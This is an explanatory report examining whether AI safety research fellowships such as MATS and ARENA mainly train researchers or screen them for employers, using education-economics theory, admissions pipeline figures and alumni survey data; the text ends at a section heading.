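# Do AI safety research fellowships train researchers or mainly screen them for employers?

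## What AI safety research fellowships do and what is in dispute

An AI safety research fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research placement, usually two to six months long, in which a fellow works under an experienced mentor on reducing the dangers of advanced AI. Many fellows come from other fields, such as physics, mathematics, software or policy. Most produce a paper or something close to one, and many later take jobs in AI safety. The programmes have grown quickly. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 fellowships and courses, evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters (2026) put spending on such programmes so far at $70 million or more and cited an estimate that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026.

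People disagree about what explains the alumni's careers. The training view is that fellowships improve fellows' skills, while the screening view is that they mainly find people who were already capable and identify them to employers and grantmakers.

### From application to extension

MATS, a large fellowship based in Berkeley and London, has public terms and is fairly representative of how the mentored programmes run. According to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, an unsigned analysis of its admissions data, a cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and roughly 2,200 people applied for cohort 10.0, in summer 2026. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year.

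Applicants first choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, biosecurity or policy. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, those who advance then apply to streams. A stream is a group of fellows under one mentor or team, with its own research agenda. Each stream selects its own fellows, and MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, applicants may face an interview, a coding assessment or a work test, which is a graded sample of the real work.

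For the twelve-week cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. It also gives fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing power, two and a half times the stipend.

Mentors mostly help fellows by talking with them. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, but the amount varies widely. Fellows placed with the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group, often get two or three hours, while one biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings and warns that they won't include debugging code. Research managers on the MATS staff also see most fellows weekly to help with research strategy and get stalled projects moving. Fellows otherwise spend forty hours a week on their own research, alongside a cohort that shares an office, meals and housing.

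Midway through the advertised twelve weeks of MATS, fellows traditionally submit a research plan, and at the end they present their work at a symposium. Many have not finished their paper by then. They can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work submitted so far. About three-quarters of fellows continue. Assuming six-month extensions, this means that about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme is extension time (an average of 4.5 months out of 7.5).

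MATS says mentors benefit too, through research assistance and practice at mentoring. Funding for the fellowships comes largely from philanthropy. MATS is a non-profit, and in a comment on the Thomas-Walters audit, its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, counted it among the large grantees of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

### Who runs the programmes

MATS is independent of the AI companies, although many of its mentors work for them. Smaller independent programmes work in much the same way. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* gives fellows three months in London, a £12,000 stipend and a supervisor for a project on AI governance. Fellows choose the project after two weeks of exploring the field. LASR Labs, also in London, runs for thirteen weeks, pays an £11,000 stipend and aims to produce papers for machine learning conferences.

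AI companies have started their own fellowships. Anthropic began a pilot in March 2025 for 10 to 15 fellows, who would spend six months doing research with its staff without becoming employees. Anthropic said it wanted each fellow to produce a first-authored or co-first-authored paper. The programme now lasts four months and provides about $15,000 a month for compute. Anthropic has taken in more than 200 fellows, over a third of whom later joined the company full time. OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot from September 2026 to February 2027. Its fellows get a stipend, compute, OpenAI mentors and desks at Constellation, a workspace in Berkeley. They must produce substantial research, and they have no access to the company's internal systems.

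In a lab-run fellowship, the mentor's employer may later hire the fellow, and it has months to watch the fellow work. This can also happen in an independent programme such as MATS, which has an "Anthropic Stream" where all the Anthropic mentors consider a single application. The mentors pitch projects in the first week, fellows try some of them, and each fellow starts on an assigned project in week two.

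ARENA, a four-to-five-week taught course in London, is not a fellowship as defined above, because it covers housing, food and travel but pays no stipend, and participants do no research of their own until a one-week project at the end. Before that, they work through exercises in pairs, building a small language model, training agents by reinforcement learning, and writing tests of what models can do. It is relevant here because it comes closest to plain instruction and because its alumni go on to MATS and similar programmes. It is also selective, with 571 applicants and 26 finishers in summer 2026, and ARENA's report on that course lists finding high-quality participants as the first goal and teaching them as the second.

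### Two theories from the economics of education

Economists have had the same argument about university degrees for half a century. They disagree about whether graduates earn more than other people because college made them more productive or because it picked out those who already were.

The training view descends from human capital theory, which treats skill as an asset that people acquire at a cost. Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, a chapter whose earliest version dates from 1962, starts from workers who learn on the job and produce more later as a result. The cost includes the trainee's time, the teacher's effort and the equipment. Becker separated training that is useful to one particular firm from general training, which raises a worker's output at other firms too. A doctor who interned at one hospital is just as useful at the next. In a competitive market, rival firms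 will bid that doctor's wage up to the full value of the new skill, so the hospital that did the training cannot recover its outlay. Becker concluded that trainees must pay for general training themselves, by accepting a lower wage while they learn:

W₀ = MP₀′ − C

Here W₀ is the wage during training, MP₀′ is what the trainee could have produced by working instead, and C is the total cost of the training. Research skill looks fairly general in this sense. Fellows who give up a better salary pay some of C, but a donor or an AI company pays much of the rest.

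The screening view comes from work on hiring under uncertainty. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because employers cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be and may not find out for some time afterwards. Applicants can signal their ability by taking a costly step, but this works only if the step costs able people less than it costs others. Otherwise everyone would make the same choice. In Spence's example, one group of workers is twice as productive as the other and can get through school at half the cost. An employer who reserves the high wage for people with enough schooling will find that the policy works, even though the schooling taught them nothing. Spence thought that admissions procedures could be analysed in the same way.

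Screening approaches the same problem as signalling from the other side, with an employer or programme using a test or trial to sort applicants by ability. Kurlat and Scheuer note that economists have traditionally chosen between the two words according to which party proposes the terms. Kenneth Arrow's 1973 paper *Higher Education as a Filter* presents the starkest version, which models college as improving neither knowledge nor habits and only sorting people for employers. Arrow did not think this was the whole truth. In the passages in Econlib's *What Arrow Said* (2012), he says that professional schools and science courses plainly teach real skills, and that a one-sided model was easier to develop.

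Burdett (1976), in *The Testing and Sorting Functions of Higher Education*, found an ambiguity in Arrow's model that also applies to fellowships. In Arrow's model, a college filters students at admission and again at graduation. But if it only groups them by what their school records already showed, an employer could have used those records to hire them at eighteen. Burdett called this sorting, and used "testing" only for cases where the college produces new information. MATS also filters twice, at admission and when it selects fellows for its extension. Where admission rests on CVs, employers could do the screening themselves. But a mentor who has watched someone do research for three months probably knows things that no CV would show.

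Screening can be useful. In the simplest model in Stiglitz's *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income* (1975), labelling people by ability only moves income from the less able to the more able, at some cost. But when jobs differ, knowing what each person is good at lets employers place people where they produce more, which can raise total output.

### Why placement rates cannot settle it

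On either view, alumni should do better than other people, because fellowships either taught them something or selected people who were already better. Showing that fellows were already capable when they arrived doesn't refute the training view, since Becker listed the tendency of more capable people to get more training among the facts that human capital theory explains.

A placement count can mislead. For example, when ARENA's summer 2026 course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

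Admitting fellows by lottery would remove differences in prior ability but still leave part of the question open. As Marginal Revolution's *When are signaling and human capital theories of education observationally equivalent?* (2011) points out, someone who gets more education by chance may earn more because they learned more, or because employers group them with more productive peers. Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, argued that evidence can rule out a pure version of either theory but cannot determine how much each contributes. One of the paper's examples is a Colombian economics and business programme that cut its required coursework, after which graduates' early earnings suffered. The graduates may have been less skilled, but leading employers there also set applicants written exams that covered the dropped material, so graduates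 could have lost out whether or not the material made anyone better at the job. A fellow's first paper poses the same difficulty, because writing it may teach the fellow how to do research, and hiring managers also read it.

### Four parts of a fellow's success

Huntington-Klein's suggestion was to trace the separate channels through which education affects people's lives, and to stop trying to divide the total between two theories. For fellowships, four parts cover most of the ground. Suppose a fellow joins a company's safety team a year after finishing. Her success may owe something to each of these:

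- prior ability, meaning what she could already do when she applied;
- skill gained in the programme, from coding to research taste (skill in choosing problems and experiments and in judging when to change course);
- certification, meaning what the programme's name and her mentor's reference tell an employer who could not otherwise judge her;
- contacts, the people she met there who later pass on openings, write papers with her or fund her.

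People who think fellowships mainly train researchers emphasize the skills a fellow gains, while people who think they mainly screen researchers emphasize her prior ability and the certification she receives. Contacts could fit either view, since a colleague she meets might teach her something or vouch for her. Of these factors, she would have had only her prior ability without the programme. Certification benefits her even if she learned nothing.

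Both views can be partly true, and the people who run the programmes talk as if they are. MATS describes its aim as to "find and train" talented people, and Kidd has written that it deliberately selects the strongest applicants and then gives them all the resources they need. The effects of selection and training may also multiply, in which case they can't be divided into shares that add up to 100%. Marginal Revolution's *Some dangers in estimating signaling and human capital premia* (2013) gives the hypothetical example of someone who signals their way into a first job, learns a great deal there, and earns more for life. That person needed the signal to get the job, and the signal would have been worth much less if they had learned nothing there.

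### Counterfactual value

The figure that matters to a funder is a fellowship's counterfactual value, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Placement statistics don't measure this. Suppose a physicist finishes a fellowship in April and starts a safety job in May. The statistics include her whether or not she would have entered the field without the fellowship. If she would have found the same job by November anyway, the programme gained the field six months of her work, but if she would have stayed in physics, it gained the field all the work she goes on to do in safety.

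That example leaves out the employer, who might have filled the post with someone else. Thomas-Walters counts a placement as growth for the field only if the fellow would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the role. If an equally good person would have taken it, the result is displacement, with one able researcher in the post instead of another. Kidd answered that MATS does not claim to be the deciding factor in every hire and mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, which in the physicist's case means the six months.

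## How applicants are selected

According to Kidd, MATS's admission rate fell from 33% in summer 2022, when anyone could apply for the first time, to 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who submitted the first stage; among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. This is consistent with other records. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows, and *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data, reports 1,454 completed applications for that cohort, which gives 6.7%.

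MATS's acceptance rate fell because applications grew much faster than places. *Summer 2022* reports a cohort of 31 fellows, so a 33% acceptance rate implies fewer than a hundred applicants. Three years later, MATS had three times as many fellows and more than twenty times as many applicants.

In summer 2026, 2,203 people completed applications and 126 (5.7%) got offers. Since this rate is based on completed applications, the closest comparison from the year before is the 7% rate. In its advice to applicants, MATS says it selects about 4–7%.

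Anthropic doesn't give the number of applicants in its latest call for fellows, and neither does Constellation on its *Astra Fellowship* page, which advertises five months of mentored research in Berkeley. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pays no stipend, does publish acceptance rates. In autumn 2025, it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten, according to its *Advice for applying*.

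### The summer 2026 pipeline

Until 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. Cohort 10.0 was the first to go through a central review, which the unsigned analysis describes in detail. Its overview page, *MATS fellow selection*, is dated 10 May 2026 and names no publisher. The analysis looks like internal MATS work because it uses application records and mentor evaluations from five cohorts and ends with recommendations for the next one. Its text and tables don't always agree, so the counts below come from the table in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

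| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Got a ranking from a stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose their tracks. A large language model then removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, about one in ten. For each pairing of applicant and stream, it also made one of four recommendations, from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Streams later saw these recommendations but made their own decisions. The model's threshold for "advance" was low, and streams ranked the applicant in only about 3% of the cases where it made that recommendation.

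The biggest cut came next. A language model graded each applicant's materials against rubrics, and for the empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants chose, MATS combined the grades into a composite score:

Composite = 0.50 × m × RS + 0.35 × TE + 0.15 × SS

TE = 0.50 × MLE + 0.30 × SWE + 0.20 × Math

RS stands for research skills, TE for technical execution and SS for soft skills. Technical execution combines machine learning engineering (MLE), software engineering (SWE) and mathematics. The multiplier m is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent field and 0.60 if it is in a distant one.

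Suppose two applicants both get 3 out of 4 on everything. The one who has already done closely related research scores 3.0, while the one from a distant field scores 2.4, slightly below the average of 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached stream review. A perfect mark in mathematics would raise the second applicant's score by only 0.07, because mathematics makes up 7% of the total. The formula therefore favours people who already have relevant research experience, who may also have less to learn from a fellowship.

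This stage removed 1,187 people, 60% of those still under consideration. The text of the analysis gives the number who advanced as about 600, but the table lists 804. The smaller number may cover only the empirical track, for which the table lists 638.

The cutoff was also less strict than the text of *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* suggests. Almost everyone in the top fifth of empirical applicants reached stream review, as did 58% of the next fifth. The text says that people in the bottom three-fifths "essentially never" got there, but the table shows that between 16% and 31% of them did. Some got there by other routes. MATS advanced 14 people for coding-test scores in the top tenth and another 133 because the language model had recommended them to particular streams. Others probably got there through a different track, since many people chose more than one.

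Applicants who advanced could apply to any number of streams. Streams interviewed applicants, set their own tests and ranked the ones they wanted. In total they ranked 189 people, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waitlist.

MATS has since added more testing at the start. Applicants for the cohort beginning in January 2027 took a 20-minute reasoning test with their first application. Empirical-track applicants who advanced then took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they could choose streams. Final offers depend on how applicants and mentors rank each other.

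### The work tests

For cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, MATS used a standard coding test from CodeSignal, a company that sells assessments to employers. Candidates have 90 minutes to complete a single programming project with four levels. According to CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment (ICA) rules*, they start with basic operations, add data processing, and then extend the program twice more without breaking their earlier code. Scores run from 200 to 600. Candidates may take the test twice in 180 days if a company invites them again. The project requires no specialist knowledge, so the test measures quick, orderly programming rather than the ability to choose a research question or design an experiment.

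*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports coding test scores for 499 applicants to MATS cohort 7.0, of whom 60 met the mentors' bar for admission. For cohort 8.0, 72 of 894 scored applicants met the bar, and for cohort 9.0, 117 of 924 did. Mentors considered much besides the coding test, so these figures are not its pass rates. Applicants to cohort 10.0 took a custom version of the test about building a chatbot service.

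Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream called the Megastream. Its test, a five-hour research engineering exercise that applicants complete at home, is longer and closer to the work its fellows do. The stream first reviewed about 600 empirical applicants and sent the exercise to between 80 and 112 of them. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people completed it and six got offers. Those six averaged 31.8 points, compared with 22.2 for the 80 whom the stream rejected after the test. But 29% of those 80, or about 23 people, got a ranking from some stream, which suggests that many of the people the Megastream turned down were good enough for another mentor.

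Neel Nanda leads research at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Applicants to his stream choose an open problem in the field and spend about 12 hours on it, with a limit of 20. They then send him a write-up of what they learned, and can spend up to two more hours on a summary. Nanda looks for a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and good judgement about what to try. He says his ideal application teaches him something new.

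In the round that opened in August 2025, Nanda planned to take about 32 people into a paid five-week online phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation followed by a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs. About eight would continue to the twelve-week fellowship in Berkeley, chosen mainly on their sprint work. Nanda therefore sees applicants do research twice before he commits to supervising them, the second time for two full weeks, but he still calls the process very noisy. This part of the selection may also teach something to the people who leave after the sprint, since they have had five weeks of practice.

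Nanda's choices differ sharply from the central review's. In summer 2026, 23 of his trainees also went through the central MATS pipeline, and 14 of them fell short of its composite cutoff. Two serious attempts to find good researchers can therefore disagree about most of the same people. Streams still ranked eight of the 14 who fell short, and five of the nine who passed. These rankings don't show that the composite was wrong, because Nanda's own process may account for many of them. The figures also don't show whether either method identifies the people who go on to do the best research.

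### Applicants' use of AI tools

MATS uses a language model to screen and grade applications, but its *Summer 2026* prohibits applicants from using one for any part of the application unless a particular form or test allows it. MATS checks for prohibited use and may disqualify applicants for it.

Many MATS applicants seem to have used AI to write their answers. MATS ran the answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether text was written by AI. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%), and about half of all answers to the technical governance questions. These are estimates, and the analysis warns of false positives, especially for people writing in a second language who used AI only to edit. Applicants who answered more questions also had more chances of being falsely flagged.

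Applicants had to explain their reasons for their top choices. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanations were flagged for AI-written text, against 9.7% of those whose explanations looked entirely human. Reviewers may have marked down AI-written text, or weaker applicants may have relied on AI more, but the data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

AI use matters more on a test that is supposed to measure judgement. In 2026, 393 empirical applicants took an optional test of research taste, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Graders marked 24 of them as having cheated with AI tools. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that those 24 averaged 64.2 points and the 55 people in the top grade averaged 64.4, so graders could not have told the two groups apart by score alone. Anyone who cheated without getting caught would still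 be in the upper grades. Streams ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55.

Contrary to MATS's general rule, Nanda strongly encourages applicants to use language models for both coding and writing, because he wants to know how well they will do research with the tools they would actually have. He holds them responsible for the quality of the result and rejects documents that read like careless AI output. Because he allows this help, he doesn't need to detect it, but it is harder to tell what the applicant contributed, particularly as the tools improve.

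AI tools also make written answers weaker signals in Spence's sense. Able applicants used to need less effort than others to write a thoughtful 400-word answer. Now that a language model can produce a passable one in seconds, the effort is about the same for everyone. This gives programmes a reason to rely more on interviews, references and trial periods.

### What a low admission rate can show

Several things can lower a programme's admission rate without improving its selection, although people often treat a 5% rate as a sign that a programme's success comes from selection. One of them is a short initial application. MATS said the general application for summer 2026 should take one or two hours. Later stages can take much longer, and one summer 2024 applicant who had an unusual number of interviews logged 31 hours. Because the first step is so short, it is worth taking even for people with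 a small chance of admission, and their applications lower the rate.

MATS encourages people to reapply and says it often accepts people who have applied many times. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants, 567 people, had applied before. Someone who gets in on the third attempt counts as a rejection in two earlier cohorts, so the chance of ever getting in is higher than the acceptance rate for any one cohort. Streams ranked 15% of returning applicants and 6% of first-timers. This may be because some applicants improved between attempts, or because some who would have been rejected again didn't reapply.

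Applying to several programmes at once has a similar effect. Suppose a thousand people each apply to five fellowships with 50 places each, and nobody gets two offers. Each fellowship will report a 5% admission rate, although a quarter of the applicants got a place. The same thing happens inside MATS. The averages in *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* imply that 1,059 people made about 8,900 applications to streams, more than eight each. The 126 offers amount to about 1.4% of those applications, although the cohort made offers to 5.7% of its applicants.

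The number of places depends heavily on mentors. In an interview with Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. He said that 275 people had applied to be mentors for the summer and that MATS had rejected about 80% of them, though a cohort with about 100 mentors suggests a figure nearer two-thirds. He also said that at least a hundred of those rejected were above MATS's bar for excellence. So the number of mentors is limited by how many MATS takes as well as by how many are willing, and both limits reduce the places open to applicants. The 63 people on the 2026 waitlist had all impressed mentors in at least one stream, and if MATS had found room for them, its acceptance rate would have been 8.6%. SPAR also tells applicants that the difference between those it accepts and those it rejects can be small.

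Finally, the acceptance rate doesn't show how good the applicants were. Suppose two programmes each accept 100 of 2,000 applicants, a rate of 5%. If only 100 of the first programme's applicants could do the work, a perfect test would reject nobody capable. If 1,000 of the second programme's applicants could do it, at least 900 capable people would be rejected. Only the second programme would have a large supply of equally capable people to replace its fellows.

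In a public argument about whether the typical MATS fellow was getting weaker, Kidd cited the falling admission rate and rising coding scores and mentor ratings as evidence against a decline. One critic replied that the admission rate would also fall if more people were competing to look good to the selectors, and that a crowd of ambitious applicants makes it harder to find the people who care most about the problem. The falling rate is compatible with both accounts, so Kidd's case depends on the coding scores and mentor ratings.

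A low rate does show that a programme had the opportunity to select strongly. How far it used that opportunity depends on its tests. If ability and test scores both follow a bell curve, and the programme admits the top scorers, a standard formula gives the result:

average advantage in ability = r × i

The advantage is how far the ability of the people admitted exceeds that of the average applicant, measured in standard deviations. It depends on r, the correlation between test scores and real ability, and on i, the number of standard deviations by which the admitted applicants' average score exceeds that of the whole pool. The admission rate alone determines i, which is about 1.1 when a programme admits 33% of applicants and about 2.0 when it admits 5.7%.

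If the test measured ability perfectly (r = 1), admitting one applicant in twenty, the summer 2026 rate, would produce fellows who were on average two standard deviations abler than the average applicant. If r were 0.3, the gap would be 0.6 standard deviations. A programme that admitted a third of its applicants using a test twice as accurate (r = 0.6) would do slightly better, at about 0.66. If the test were unrelated to ability, admitting one applicant in twenty would be the same as choosing fellows at random.

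A programme can be hard to get into and still teach its fellows a great deal. ARENA, for example, is about as selective as MATS but spends most of its weeks on instruction.

Kidd's account of what MATS selects for is better evidence of its priorities than the admission rate. He told Haimes that MATS picks "the best people" rather than those it could make the largest difference to. A programme trying to add as much skill as possible would look for applicants with the most to gain, some of whom would be weaker on arrival. MATS instead looks for people it can move fastest into leading research, hoping they will then mentor others.

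## The case that fellowships build research skill

Even strong newcomers usually lack some of the skills that research depends on. Someone can have a physics doctorate and a perfect coding score and still be bad at deciding which question about a language model is worth three months of work. On the training view, people learn this judgment mainly through apprenticeship, by working on a real problem with someone who already has it. Doctoral students learn this way, and a fellowship offers a shorter apprenticeship to people who may have no other supervisor in the field.

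Nanda, the Google DeepMind interpretability researcher, has supervised more than 30 MATS papers and gives an unusually detailed account of how this works.

### Why taste is slow to learn alone

In *My Research Process*, Nanda argues that talent matters but that research taste is mostly learned. He compares a newcomer's intuition to an untrained neural network, which guesses badly until it has been trained on many examples.

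Researchers get feedback slowly on their decisions about what to work on. They find out within minutes whether code runs, and often within hours or days what an experiment shows, but it can take weeks to learn whether a line of work deserved more effort and months to learn whether the original idea was any good. A researcher working alone might get feedback on only two or three project choices in a year.

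Newcomers can learn from papers how language models work and which techniques exist, but papers are a biased sample because researchers publish more of their successes than their failures. Nanda also says that research taste from other fields often transfers poorly and can bring bad habits. If he is right, even a very capable physicist still has something important to learn.

### What a supervisor adds

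Nanda says his main role is to lend fellows his research taste while they develop their own. He helps them choose a problem, decide what to do next and abandon dead ends. When they design an experiment, he looks for other explanations of the result and judges whether the evidence would be strong enough. He also knows the field, so he can point out a paper or technique that saves them from repeating old work. He thinks one of the most valuable things he does is press fellows to change course.

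Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week. He argues that even this short time can help, because research taste takes a long time to gain but very little time to use. When he started supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting could make.

In an invented example, two fellows want to know whether a language model internally tracks whether a statement is true. At the first meeting, their supervisor tells them that others have already shown something similar, and suggests a narrower question they could answer in a few weeks. By week three, they have trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity that distinguishes true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy. The supervisor asks whether it might only be detecting the word "not". The fellows write a set of statements to check, and the classifier fails on them. They want to spend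 two more weeks trying to fix it, but the supervisor tells them to drop it and try a different method.

The supervisor's decisions improve the project but may not teach the fellows anything. Fellows also have to learn to make these decisions themselves. Nanda recommends that they write down their questions before each meeting and predict the mentor's answers. When an answer surprises them, they should ask what the mentor saw that they missed, then repeat the reasoning in their own words and ask what they have left out. They can also score project ideas out of ten before looking at the mentor's scores.

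A mentor's feedback works like labelled examples in machine learning, while a researcher working alone has to learn by trial and error. If a mentor corrects five of a fellow's research judgements at each weekly meeting, the fellow gets 60 corrections in twelve weeks. It can take about that long to find out whether a single project was a good idea.

Staying with one project also lets fellows see whether the advice worked. Nanda says newcomers usually become confident in their ideas well before their intuitions are reliable, and that watching some of their exciting ideas fail tends to help a lot.

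Nanda expects the ability to choose problems to develop slowly, since feedback on those choices can take months or years, and he tells newcomers to rely on mentors for it at first. If he is right, a good paper from a fellowship reflects the mentor's taste as well as the fellow's. The fellow's next project, chosen without the mentor, would be a better test of what the fellow learned. A twelve-week fellowship seems more likely to improve someone's experiments and day-to-day decisions than their ability to set a research agenda.

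### Results from Nanda's stream

Five of Nanda's eight fellows in MATS cohort 8.0 started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. Halfway through the programme, he reported that they were doing very well. He also said that all his recent fellows had published a paper as joint first author at a top machine learning conference.

People who knew little about a subfield and soon published in it must have learned something quickly. But Nanda had already seen them do good research in the sprint that largely decides admission, and they may have had years of experience in other fields. Mikhail, who wrote a guide to these programmes for early-career researchers, estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median person entering a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top conference or the equivalent. If so, the programme has less to teach them. Nanda says, however,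 that even fellows who arrived with several strong interpretability papers told him he had added a fair amount.

Nanda's five-week preparatory phase is a cleaner test, because most participants don't get into the main fellowship. The median participant rates it as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Most leave without the fellowship's name on their CVs, so they probably aren't just rating the credential. But participants got more than instruction. In cohort 8.0, Nanda helped eight to ten of those who went no further in his stream turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part.

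Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in MATS's retrospective on winter 2023–24 that 14 people audited Nanda's preparatory phase knowing they could not continue to the fellowship. They presumably expected to learn something, or at least to meet people. As far as MATS knows, though, none of the 14 completed the research sprint, the part most like an apprenticeship.

### What alumni credit

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46%) responded. It asked those who had got past a first-round job interview how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was improved research or technical skills (49%), followed by legible career capital, meaning achievements that employers can easily recognise (38%). Since 54% of respondents had got past a first interview, these percentages probably represent about 19 and 15 people. A difference of four people is weak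 evidence that skill mattered more.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. The unsigned analysis of MATS data, which uses 106 of them, gives these counts for what alumni credited:

| What helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
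| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common single answer in the analysis's table, with 32 mentions. According to the text, alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the CV, connections and references are counted as one category, which has 75 mentions. Some alumni gave more than one answer, so those 75 mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people. Successful and engaged alumni were also more likely to respond, according to the analysis.

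These categories overlap, so it is hard to say whether the surveys favour either view. Mikhail thinks a fellow's output adds much more to a CV than the programme's name, so a fellow who publishes a paper could credit either skill or a stronger CV. One alum in the 2024 survey credited both, saying the skills and workshop paper from MATS led directly to a job in alignment.

Of the 2024 respondents, 72% called mentorship either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of what they gained, and 82% said the same about their peers. The figure for peers slightly complicates the apprenticeship explanation, since peers are also contacts, and 63% of respondents met a research collaborator through MATS.

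Alumni got less from mentors who had very little time for them or less mentoring experience. This is some of the better evidence that fellowships train researchers, because a mentor's name looks the same on a CV however many hours they spent with the fellow. But a mentor who spends more time with a fellow can also write a better-informed reference.

A few alumni doubted that they had learned the right things. One, a former machine learning engineer, thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. This could affect whether fellows get hired, because Nanda says that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers. He knows of few ways to develop deep engineering skill except by working on large, complex codebases. A fellow who works on small research projects could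 therefore become a much better researcher and still be turned down for weak engineering.

### Measuring skill before and after

Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 fellows to rate themselves out of ten at the start and end of the ten-week programme. Average self-ratings rose by 1.53 points for technical skill, 1.93 for knowledge of the field, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for the ability to explain how their work would reduce AI risk.

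Fellows rated their own taste on a scale where 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but might not find a better direction, and 8 meant they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions on their own. A gain of 1.35 points is a little under half the distance between the two, which would be a large improvement for ten weeks if the ratings were accurate.

Self-ratings can overstate or understate improvement. People who have just spent ten weeks on something want to believe it was worthwhile. They may also discover how much they don't know, which is one of MATS's explanations for why some fellows' scores fell. Mentors tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves, but mentors gave ratings only once, halfway through, so these can't show whether anyone improved. MATS alumni also graded each fellow's research plan, with a median score of 76 out of 100, but there was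 no earlier plan to compare it with.

ARENA, the taught course in London, has more regular before-and-after data. Participants rate their own competence in each subject on a scale from complete beginner to complete expert. The results from ARENA's fifth cohort, ARENA's seventh in January 2026 and ARENA's eighth that summer look much alike:

| Subject | ARENA 5.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
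| Interpretability | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 6.4 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluating language models | 3.9 to 7.5 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

These gains of about three points are roughly twice those of the MATS fellows. The scales differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Nanda's view that people learn faster when feedback is quick. ARENA participants spend most of their time on exercises that either work or don't, while MATS fellows spend theirs on open questions.

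ARENA also asks participants how confident they are in specific tasks. In the eighth cohort, confidence rose from 3.3 to 7.9 for building one standard type of reinforcement learning agent, and from 6.6 to 9.2 for building a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. These questions are less open to interpretation, since someone who has just built an agent has good reason to think they could do it again. But they still measure confidence, and a timed exercise at the start and end would be more convincing.

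To check for bias, ARENA asked participants at the end whether their initial self-ratings had been accurate. In the seventh cohort, roughly equal numbers thought their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. Most of the eighth cohort thought theirs had been accurate, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make their improvement look larger than it was. ARENA doesn't take the ratings at face value when comparing cohorts. The eighth cohort started with lower scores than the seventh despite stiffer competition for places, which ARENA attributes to its many doctoral researchers from other fields, who were especially aware of what they didn't know.

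Even perfectly accurate ratings would not show how much of the improvement came from the programme, because people also learn on their own. ARENA's eighth cohort estimated that the four weeks of taught material would have taken them about 9.6 weeks alone. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning and only 1.3 for evaluations, each of which took one week on the course. Yet their largest self-rated gain in the table was in evaluations, the subject where they thought the course saved them the least time.

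Participants might not have done the work at all without a program. One said the main benefit was structure and motivation to learn the material, more than speed. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* provides similar evidence from TARA, a part-time course that teaches ARENA's curriculum in Saturday sessions. TARA participants put their chance of finishing the curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of the 19 who answered put it at 30% or lower. A course that gets people to finish increases their skill, even if a disciplined person could have learned the same things from the free online material.

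Better AI tools may also explain some of the improvement in fellows' work. Nanda wrote in September 2025 that his fellows had become strikingly better over a recent six-month period, and attributed a good part of this to better language models. A fellow may produce more in month nine than in month one because they have learned to do research or because they have a better coding assistant.

### Is three months long enough?

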